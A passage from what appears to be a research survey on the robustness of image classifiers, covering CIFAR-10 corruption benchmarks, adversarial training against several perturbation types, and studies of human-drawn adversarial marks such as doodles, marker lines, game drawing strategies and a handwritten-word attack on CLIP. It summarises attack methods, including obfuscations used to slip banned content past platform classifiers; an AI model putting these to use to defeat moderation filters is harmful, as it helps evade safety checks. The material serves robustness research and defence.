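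AugMix shrank the ResNeXt's accuracy gap from 23.2 points to 6.7 and hardly changed clean accuracy on any of the networks. It also made the ResNeXt's label less likely to change between neighbouring frames in CIFAR-10-P, a companion set of short sequences in which a picture gradually changes. The label differed 1.5% of the time, down from 4.0%.

Most of the gain comes from the variety of transformations. On the WideResNet-40-2, applying a single random chain of transformations raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.0%. Mixing several chains raised it to 86.9%, and the consistency term added the last 1.9 points.

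### The top of the ranking

Two entries tie for first place in RobustBench's corruption table, both with 92.78% accuracy on corrupted images. One is an ensemble of WideResNet-18-2 networks, each with 95% of its weights removed. Its accuracy on clean images is 96.56%, only 3.78 points higher. The other, NoisyMix, is a single WideResNet-28-4 trained with image transformations, injected noise and a stability term. Its clean accuracy is 96.73%.

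Removing weights is probably not what makes the ensemble robust. When Ueno and colleagues used their own method to remove 90% of their ResNet-18's weights, its accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly, from 78.19% to 77.74%. It fell more with the other methods they tried. A single network on the leaderboard with 95% of its weights removed reaches 90.94%, but it was trained with AugMix.

An August 2025 copy of the table has no entries newer than 2022, so it may not include the best current networks. The ResNet-18 from 2026 scores below the leading networks, but it was built to test ways of removing weights rather than to set a record.

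### Do the gains depend on similar corruptions?

A test can be unfair even when its corruptions are left out of training, because the training augmentations may resemble them. AugMix, for example, overlays shifted copies of an image, which can look a lot like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on such overlays, using one type of transformation at a time. Geometric transformations such as shifts greatly improved accuracy under motion blur, but colour transformations did not help.

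Two alterations count as similar if they cause similar average changes in the last hidden layer of a standard network, measured against unaltered images. The distance from a training method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average change to that of the closest of 100,000 random training alterations. The measure uses the closest alteration rather than the average because rare examples are enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption. In one test, a network stayed accurate under impulse noise until almost none of its training images contained any.

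In one study, researchers trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the corruption's distance from the training images was above 0.6, so networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training images. Results from Yin and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained networks on all but one of the test corruptions, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 72.73% to 94.48% under Gaussian blur and from 54.28% to 90.16% under impulse noise.

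If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones and kept the ten that were furthest from CIFAR-10-C by their measure, including ripples, sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They chose the severities so that a standard network found the new set no harder than the old one. All the networks below are WideResNet-40-2:

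| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.0% | 72.9% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | 7.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | 10.0 points | 3.3 points |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | 15.9 points | 11.1 points |

AutoAugment is a set of transformations that a search selected for high accuracy on unaltered images. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random part of each training image, kept only a third of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept about 70%.

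Even the remaining third may overstate Patch Gaussian's benefit. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that one of the ten new corruptions, a kind of noise, resembles impulse noise more than the measure suggests. Without that corruption, Patch Gaussian averages 74.5% and the standard network 74.6%. AugMix still leads by 8.7 points, so the objection explains a good part of AugMix's gain but not most.

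The choice of corruptions matters a great deal when there are only ten or fifteen types. Mintun and colleagues compare the types to training and test examples, and argue that researchers should set aside some dissimilar corruptions for a final test.

### Fine detail and broad changes

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven gains by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are gradual changes from light to dark and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than a photograph does, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and low contrast mostly affect the low frequencies.

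They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks in several ways and compared the results by corruption:

| | Standard | Trained on noisy images | Fine detail filtered out | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 93.69% | 92.35% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 74.47% | 78.34% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 89.83% | 91.56% | 70.66% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 79.07% | 89.29% | 88.40% |
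| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 81.91% | 94.63% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 69.17% | 95.26% |
| Average of 15 types | 77.28% | 82.92% | 82.99% | 86.13% |

Training on noisy images improved accuracy under shot noise by 24.60 points but lowered it under reduced contrast by 25.22. This is probably because the network learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. The results in the third column support this explanation. That network was trained on images with fine detail filtered out and no noise added, and its accuracy also rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast.

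A more direct test added one wave pattern at a time, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 test images. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network resisted the high frequencies much better and the lowest ones slightly worse.

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise does not protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and it did worse on foggy images at every severity. At the highest severity, its accuracy fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not without the low frequencies, which contain most of a natural image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to the low frequencies destroy the statistical regularities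 of natural images. Fog is also an exception to Mintun and colleagues' distance measure, which fails to predict AutoAugment's error on it.

AutoAugment avoids most of the trade-off. It did worse than ordinary training on only one of the 15 corruption types, pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. The variety of its alterations probably keeps the network from relying too much on either fine detail or broad patterns. In the wave test, AutoAugment still made the network more fragile at some frequencies.

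The analysis also explains why blurring or compressing an image is a poor defence against computed noise. The changes PGD makes to a standard network's images are spread evenly over all frequencies, so removing fine detail leaves the lower-frequency changes in place. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for harmful changes at lower frequencies, where the standard network is fragile too.

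### New photographs with no alteration

Some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with corruption. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new, unaltered test images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. They took the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and matched CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords, such as "stealth bomber" within the airplane class. One researcher selected candidates using the original instructions, and another removed unclear ones. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

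All 30 classifiers in the study were less accurate on the new images. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.7% for a WideResNet-28-10, from 97.1% to 93.0% for the best network, and from about 93% to 85% for older ResNets and VGG networks.

Recht and colleagues checked several explanations:

- Sampling error is only about 1.2 points either way on the new set.
- About 800 of the original test images are near-copies of training images, which makes the original test easier, but by at most 1 point.
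- Choosing new training settings for a VGG network recovered 0.6 points.
- Adding half of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half by less than half a point, so the new pictures are not obviously of a different kind.

The newest networks lost the least accuracy, and the ranking hardly changed. If researchers had simply tuned their networks to the old test set over the years, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the two sets differ in some small way they could not identify, and that the networks are sensitive to it.

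The WideResNet-28-10 lost 6.2 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs. Yin and colleagues tested another WideResNet-28-10, which lost an average of 6.3 points across the five severities of fog.

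## Whether protection against one kind of change helps with another

Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual limit, does not help a CIFAR-10 network with blur, fog and the other corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but training with a limit of 1/255 raises accuracy on those images by about 8 points. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* by training the same network with many limits.

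### Adversarial training tested on corruptions

Kireev and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18. When the allowed perturbations were small, they needed only one gradient step to attack each training image, which raised training time from 0.8 to 1.3 hours.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 points |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.6 points |
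| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | – | 73.8% | – |
| ℓ2 attacks, 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.2 points |

Many earlier papers concluded that adversarial training does not improve accuracy on corrupted images, or even lowers it. They mostly tested ready-made robust networks, without adjusting the size of the perturbations used in training. Larger perturbations lower accuracy on clean images, and eventually on corrupted images too.

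The average hides large differences between corruptions. These are the results for ℓ2 training at three budgets, where 0.5 is the usual one:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
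| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 types | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

At a budget of 0.1, accuracy rises on 12 of the 15 types and falls on brightness, fog and contrast. Even a budget of 0.01 lowers accuracy on low-contrast images by about 4 points. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with random noise lowered accuracy most on fog and contrast. In both cases, the cause may be that the network relies more on broad patterns.

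A budget of only 0.1 helps against the much larger Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which has an average ℓ2 size of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on severity. The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how this can happen. A random change has to be about 55 times as large as a chosen one (the square root of 3,072) to shift the classifier's total by the same amount, so a classifier that resists chosen changes of 0.1 should usually resist random changes of about 5.5. The calculation does not cover blur and fog, because they are not random in this sense.

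Training on random noise has a different weakness. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one fixed strength to every training image, the network did best on noise of nearly that strength and worse on weaker noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. Adding stronger noise to only half of the images raised this to 85.0%. That is higher than the result for adversarial training, but CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, so the test partly overlaps with the training.

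Adversarial training adds little to AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple transformations. AugMix alone reached 88.6% in these tests, and AugMix with ℓ2 attacks reached 89.0%. A variant that also attacks the values inside several layers of the network reached 89.6%.

Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets by their results on the 15 test corruptions, which could make the method look better than it is. However, choosing them on the four extra corruption types gave the same budgets for CIFAR-10.

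### Surviving most random changes

Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave a network's answer correct. For an image x with label y and random noise δ of strength γ, it is

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues estimate this from 100 random draws per image and average the results over the test images that the network labels correctly without noise. They leave out the other images because resisting noise has no value if the network's answer was already wrong.

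By this measure, adversarial training protects a ResNet-18 against random noise better than training on random noise does. But an adversarially trained network labels fewer unaltered images correctly, and the measure doesn't account for this. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough estimate for the whole test set. The noise in this table changes each colour value by a random amount of up to about 8, 20 or 31 levels.

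| Training | Clean accuracy | PRBench score, 8 levels | PRBench score, 31 levels | Whole test set, 8 levels | Whole test set, 20 levels | Whole test set, 31 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian random noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
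| PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained network has the highest PRBench score at every strength. On the whole test set, however, it does worse than the standard network at a strength of 8 levels and only catches up with the best noise-trained network at 31. It has a clear lead under strong Gaussian noise. At the largest strength tested, its estimated accuracy is 76.7%, compared with 65.8% for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

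Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for training methods specifically for random changes. This seems too strong for a network that will face only mild noise, where adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points. It is more convincing for a network that must also withstand attacks, because adversarial training also protects against random noise, while training on random noise gives hardly any protection against attacks. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network keeps 46.34% accuracy and the network trained on uniform noise keeps 0.0%.

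A hybrid method reduces this drawback somewhat. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the harmful image with the largest harmful region around it. The resulting network is 86.35% accurate on clean images and 44.01% accurate under AutoAttack, but each pass through the training images takes 160 seconds instead of 30.

### Noise inside the network

Random noise can also be part of the network itself. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, based this idea on cells in the cortex, which respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Their main experiments used a simple network with three convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, but they include a detailed test of whether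 protection against one kind of change helps with another.

The method fits the noise to one kind of change, such as rotation:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Run it on the training images and on rotated copies, and record how the values in the second convolutional layer differ.
3. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each value varies and which values vary together.
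4. Add random noise with the same covariance to that layer.
5. Keep the weights up to that layer fixed and retrain the later layers on unaltered images.

The noise is strongest in the directions rotation moves the layer's values, so later layers learn not to rely on those directions. For comparison, Preble and colleagues also tried noise set without regard to which values vary together, and noise that is equally strong in every direction.

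| Change to the image | No added noise | Equal noise | Noise with the full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Square Attack, budget 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Rotation | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The figures are shares of images labelled correctly. A budget of 0.16 is about 41 pixel levels, far more than the usual 8 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, each row comes from different networks, whose noise was fitted to the change in that row, so the column does not show a single network that resists almost everything.

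Preble and colleagues found that noise fitted to one kind of change lost most of its benefit when networks were tested on others. Noise fitted to rotation, motion blur or a black square covering part of the picture gave little or no protection against other changes. Some protection carried over between Gaussian and impulse noise, and between snow and brightness. It carried over much better between attacks. Noise fitted to one gradient attack worked about equally well against the others, and noise fitted to random Gaussian changes worked nearly as well. Against a strong version of Auto-PGD, the Gaussian version was slightly better, at 0.33 compared with 0.25.

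The fitted noise's results under attack may be too high, because the paper does not describe averaging the gradient over many noise draws. Adversarial training still did better, reaching 0.74 under PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 0.57 for the fitted noise. Stronger noise also lowered clean accuracy, though the paper shows this only in charts.

Preble and colleagues ran one CIFAR-10 experiment, using a small vision transformer with over 98% clean accuracy. Fitted noise significantly improved its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 8/255 when the noise strength was well chosen. They did not test this network on other kinds of change.

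### When two kinds of protection conflict

A network may be unable to resist two kinds of change at once, no matter how it is trained. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which the data have one strong feature and many weak ones.

In that example, the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. Now add an attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. A budget of 2 is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spread over 900 weak features it would barely move them. The two attacks can then produce inputs that look the same:

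| True label | Attack | Strong feature usually suggests | Weak features suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞, reverses the weak features | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1, reverses the strong feature | +1 | −1 |

The correct label is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so either answer is wrong in one of them. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100% and average at most 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

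Protection against rotations and shifts conflicts with protection against ℓ∞ noise in nearly the same way. Suppose the features form a grid, like pixels. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore the strong feature and rely on the weak ones, which look much the same when moved, but then small noise makes it fail.

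CIFAR-10 is much more complicated than this example, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained wide residual networks on it. Their ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and their ℓ1 budget allowed changes totalling 2,000 levels, enough to turn about eight colour values from 0 to 255. They used the same rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues, and measured each accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | Worst rotation and shift |
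|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | about 9% |
| ℓ1 noise | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | – | 0.0% | – | about 83% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |

Training against ℓ1 noise gives substantial protection against ℓ∞ noise, but training against ℓ∞ noise gives much less protection against ℓ1 noise. Training against noise gives almost no protection against rotation, and vice versa.

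The network in the last row was trained on whichever of the two attacks caused the higher loss on each image. When an attacker can also choose the more harmful attack for each image, the network's accuracy is 61.1%. The best one could hope for is 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores, so combining the two kinds of protection lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Combining protection against ℓ∞ noise and rotations lowers it by a similar amount, to 65.7% from a possible 71.0%. Training time also grows with each added kind of attack, because training has to run every attack on every image.

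These losses are far smaller than in the theoretical example. The networks trained against two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on their training images but struggled to generalise to new ones. More training images might therefore reduce the loss, although Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised the training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

Vulnerability to the two kinds of noise also overlaps heavily. If withstanding one attack were independent of withstanding the other, the 65.7% and 62.5% in the last row would imply that only about 41% of images withstand both. The actual figure is 61.1%, so most images withstand both attacks or neither.

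An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one image, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Mixing rotation with ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while mixing the two kinds of noise lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This agrees with another of their proofs, which shows that for a linear classifier, a mixture of two such kinds of noise is no stronger than the better of the two, but a mixture of noise and rotation can be.

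Mixed attacks could also defeat a shortcut that Tramèr and Boneh describe. Rotated images have black corners, so a program could send them to the rotation-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. This would give the best possible average over separate attacks, but a rotated image with added noise would go to the rotation-trained network, whose accuracy under the full noise budget is zero.

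### Nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths

Two or three kinds of attack are only a few of those an attacker could try. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds, each at 20 strengths, or 180 attacks per network. The nine are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, recolouring of individual pixels, StAdv's small pixel shifts, elastic distortion, two attacks through JPEG compression, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. None of the networks had been trained on all nine.

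Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on exactly the attack in question:

score = 100 × (network's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

If a network labels 30% of images correctly under an attack and the specialist labels 60%, the score is 50.

Dai and colleagues rank the networks by their average score and by their lowest score on any of the 180 attacks. The highest average is 67.76, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on all three kinds of noise with extra photographs. The network that ranks first by lowest score is a ResNet-50 trained on changes limited by visual similarity, and it scores only 3.30. Because no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, a score of 3.30 means the network labels at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, fewer than random guessing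 would.

This result depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, since one very strong setting is enough to sharply reduce a network's lowest score. But the test is lenient in one respect, because that score is based on the single attack that does the most harm on average, whereas a real attacker could choose a different one for each image. Talluri also reports a 23.5-point difference between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks.

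Changes that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average score on elastic distortion was 38.48, from a network trained only on ℓ∞ noise, and the best on StAdv was 50.35. Training on more kinds of noise does not seem to solve this, since neither score came from the three networks with the best overall averages.

When Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to a ResNet-18's training data, its average score rose to 69.14 but its lowest score hardly changed. They used somewhat weaker noise attacks in this test, so the figure is not directly comparable with the ranking. Longer training raised the average score but reduced the lowest, because the network became more vulnerable to elastic distortion. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, possibly because the larger networks fitted the training attack too closely.

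## Alterations drawn by people

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people altered CIFAR-10 images by hand to mislead a convolutional network. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019), for example, annotators judged whether altered CIFAR-10 images still belonged to their original class, but a computer had made the changes. All the results in this section therefore come from other images, mostly larger photographs and sketches.

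*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) reports that people alter images daily, and at scale, to get banned content past the classifiers on online platforms. They do not mind if the alteration is obvious, as long as viewers can still make out the content.

A person could mislead a network by copying a computer-generated mark, by inventing a mark while watching the network's outputs, or by inventing one without seeing them. These are different skills, and researchers have properly measured only copying. A drawing game shows which kinds of invented drawing work when players can see the network's outputs, but not how often players succeed. The nearest evidence for invention without feedback is a test with handwritten words, in which people used a trick that researchers already knew.

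### Copying curves

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) had a computer design one or three black curves for each photograph and then asked people to redraw them. Each is a Bézier curve, like the curved scratches described earlier, but with four control points instead of three. Two of these are the ends of the curve, and the other two pull the line to one side or the other.

The method moves the control points by following the network's gradient. Normally this would fail for the same reason as on the staircase described earlier, because a pixel is either under the stroke or not, and a tiny movement of the curve usually changes nothing. Nara and Matsui therefore used a drawing program that supplies a usable gradient. They also had to allow for clumsy copying, so the computer distorts its own curves during the search:

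1. Start with random curves.
2. Make ten copies of the curves, each slightly shifted, turned or stretched at random, and lay each copy over the photograph.
3. Move the control points to lower the network's confidence in the correct class across the ten copies.
4. Test the new curves with ten fresh distortions. If the network gives the correct answer for any of them, go back to step 2.
5. Once all ten succeed, save the curves and start to penalise the area they cover. Keep the smallest version that passes the test.

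The search makes 10,000 updates, which takes about half an hour. If it fails, it starts again from new random curves, with at most three attempts per image. The order of the last two steps matters because when the method shrank the curves from the beginning, it often failed to fool the network.

The photographs came from Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 classes and images of about 200 by 300 pixels. For each of two networks, Nara and Matsui took 400 images that the network labelled correctly. Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then redrew the successful curves on their own computers and tablets, most often in Microsoft Paint.

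| Network | Curves | Successes by computer, out of 400 | Successes when copied by hand | Share that survived copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| Vision transformer | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

Hand-drawn copies with three curves fooled the ResNet-50 on 52% of the 400 images. Nobody redrew the curves that had failed, although a careless copy might occasionally have worked.

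The experiment has no control group of people drawing arbitrary curves, so some of the errors may come from having any black line across the picture. When Nara and Matsui showed each network the copied doodles designed for the other, it mislabelled 17% to 27% of the images it had previously labelled correctly, which gives a rough idea of the effect of an arbitrary line. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on designing the curves for the particular network.

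The paper also reports a search for rules that a person could follow without a template. Three small circles drawn on a helicopter made the ResNet-50 classify it as "airplane", and the same idea worked on other helicopter pictures. One curve drawn across a leopard's body produced the label "mayfly". These rules are a step from copying alterations towards inventing them, but the paper gives only examples and no success rate.

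Some doodles made the network misclassify images by hiding the features it relied on. One covered the lower left of a crab, and the network then focused on a single leg and classified the image as an ant. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that their strokes sometimes destroy the meaning of an image, and they did not ask anyone to label the altered images.

### Copying straight lines with a marker

Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, used straight black lines, which are easier to draw. They attacked a small classifier from the YOLO family, best known for finding objects in pictures, and tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs. Every 100 steps, the method adds ten random lines and calculates how strongly the loss depends on the position of each line's ends. It then keeps the most influential lines, one more than before, up to a set maximum.

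On the computer, one line changed the network's answer for 15.2% of the images, four lines for 54.8%, nine for 81.8% and twelve for 87.8%. These figures count any change of answer, even when the first answer was wrong. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also similar to each other, and some of the changes were small, such as from "cockatoo" to "albatross" or from "tree frog" to "chameleon".

Four people then copied lines onto printed photographs with a black marker. Some of the lines came from a version of the method that allows for drawing errors. During the search, this version moves each end of a line by up to 2.5% of the image's size in either direction and erases a quarter of the line's pixels. The table shows how often the hand-drawn lines changed the network's answer.

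| Lines designed | 3 to 7 lines | 8 to 12 lines | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without allowance for errors | 62.5% | 34.8% | 46.2% |
| With allowance for errors | 100.0% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Allowing for errors clearly helped. More surprisingly, drawings with more lines worked less often, the reverse of the result on the computer. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that people struggle to copy many lines accurately. Alternatively, the search may have used more lines on images that were harder to change.

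These rates are less reliable than they look. The researchers left out the 34.1% of unmarked photographs for which printing and scanning alone changed the network's answer, as well as images on which the computed lines had failed. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of just 27 drawings made with the allowance for errors and 39 made without it. If so, the 100.0% represents eight drawings.

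In a separate test, four people put strips of black tape around a paper cup, following a computed pattern that left the cup uncovered. The network had classified the cup as a "beer glass", but with the tape in place it classified it as a "bucket" or "paintbrush" every time. The test used only one cup, but the tape cannot have changed the label by hiding the cup.

### Inventing drawings against a network that answers

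*iNNk* (Villareale, Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) is an online game in which one player draws a secret word and a partner tries to guess it before a neural network does. The drawer is given no computed design, but can see the network's current guess and its confidence, and so can notice which stroke raised that confidence.

The game also checks that the drawing still means something to a person, because the team scores only if the partner names the word. The designers added a meter that limits the total length of the strokes because the players' most common tactic was to fill the canvas with cross-hatching and irrelevant shapes.

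iNNk differs from an attack on a photograph in two ways. Players draw from nothing instead of altering an existing picture, and the network, which has convolutional layers, receives the pen strokes in order rather than a grid of pixels. It learned from *Quick, Draw!*, a Google collection of tens of millions of sketches in 345 categories.

Players quickly found weaknesses. In *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022), ten pairs of people with little or no knowledge of AI played 247 rounds. When a pair thought they had an effective strategy, the researchers asked them to use a different one in the next match. One pair found that drawing objects upside down worked, and concluded that the network ignores orientation. CIFAR-10 networks have much the same weakness with flipped photographs. Another pair also drew objects upside down, but lost a round and decided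 that the network had learned their strategy. The study is about how players reason, so it does not establish how often an average player beats the network.

Löwe, Villareale and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Adversarial Player Strategies in the Neural Network Game iNNk*, tried to defend the network. They watched about eight players and picked out three strategies:

- Distraction: the player draws random lines first and the object afterwards. The order matters, because the network might otherwise recognise the object before the lines appear.
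- Dotted lines: the player draws the object normally but with broken strokes.
- Rebus: the player splits the word into parts, such as a key and a wooden board for "keyboard".

The designers drew 66 to 105 imitations of each strategy. They trained one specialist network per strategy, starting from the original network's weights, and averaged the answers of all four networks. Training each specialist took less than a minute, compared with about 22 days for the original. The table shows the share of sketches labelled correctly on the first guess.

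| Network | Ordinary sketches | Distraction | Dotted lines | Rebus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distraction specialist | 80.51% | 70.00% | 0% | 16.67% |
| Dotted-line specialist | 77.80% | 10.00% | 70.37% | 0% |
| Rebus specialist | 79.32% | 13.33% | 7.41% | 11.11% |
| All four, averaged | 82.59% | 50.00% | 0% | 16.67% |

The combined network lost less than a point on ordinary sketches and recovered half of the distraction sketches. It recovered nothing on dotted lines, even though one of its four members got 70.37% right. The other three presumably outvoted that member. Protection against one strategy hardly carried over to another, and the pattern was similar for corruptions and attacks on photographs.

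The improvement during play is larger than the improvement in first guesses, because the network guesses every 2.5 seconds and never repeats a wrong guess, so it can work through its top five answers in about ten seconds. The correct word was among the combined network's top five for 70% of the distraction sketches (20% for the original network), 44.29% of the dotted ones (originally 0%) and 33.33% of the rebuses (originally 0%).

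The test sets held about ten sketches or fewer per strategy, so one sketch can move a score by ten points or more. Löwe and colleagues tested the defence on the designers' imitations of known strategies, not on new drawings by players trying to beat it. The history of defences for photographs suggests that such drawings would be a harder test.

Whether a rebus should count as fooling a network is debatable. A picture of a key beside a wooden board does not show a keyboard, and a network that answers "key" has recognised part of it correctly. Drawings that use distraction or dotted lines are closer to the altered photographs in the rest of this report, because they still show the object.

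### Writing a misleading word

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring marks that people make without feedback. Nine people photographed objects beside sticky notes on which they had written unrelated words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object.

One network tested was a convolutional ResNet-50 from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. It had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. With the writing digitally covered, it was right 97.76% of the time. With the handwriting visible, accuracy fell to 36.61%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the handwriting with the same word in a printed font, accuracy fell further, to 22.39%.

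The experiment is well controlled because only the writing differs between the three versions of each scene. But the nine participants did not have to invent anything, because they applied a finding researchers had known since 2021, that written words mislead such networks.

The sticky-note trick used on CLIP would probably fail on CIFAR-10. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and can read to some extent, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has learned only ten labels and has had little reason to connect letters with any of them. The sticky-note photographs are also 512 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 32 pixels would reduce a letter 16 pixels high to a single pixel.

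### What 32 by 32 pixels would change

Nara and Matsui ruled out CIFAR-10 for their study because its images are too small for freehand drawing. Their strokes were 1.5 pixels wide on images 224 pixels across. The thinnest line on a CIFAR-10 image is one pixel wide, nearly five times as thick relative to the image. A single line across the image covers about 3% of it, and a few could hide a bird's head or a cat's ears.

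Drawing on an enlarged copy and then shrinking it would allow finer strokes, but the shrinking would make them fainter. At 224 pixels wide, each original pixel would become a 7-by-7 block. A black line 1.5 pixels wide through the middle of a block would darken the original pixel by about a fifth after shrinking, so a colour value of 200 would drop to about 157. The line would look grey and blurred, but the change of 43 levels would still be more than five times the usual ℓ∞ budget per colour value.

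Copying a computed mark, however, would become easier, because a person using an editor that shows each pixel as a large square could reproduce the mark exactly by colouring one square at a time. The three computer-placed scratches that Jere and colleagues used covered 77 pixels on average, which would take a few minutes to colour. Copying would test patience more than drawing skill, so the interesting question on CIFAR-10 is whether people can invent harmful marks.

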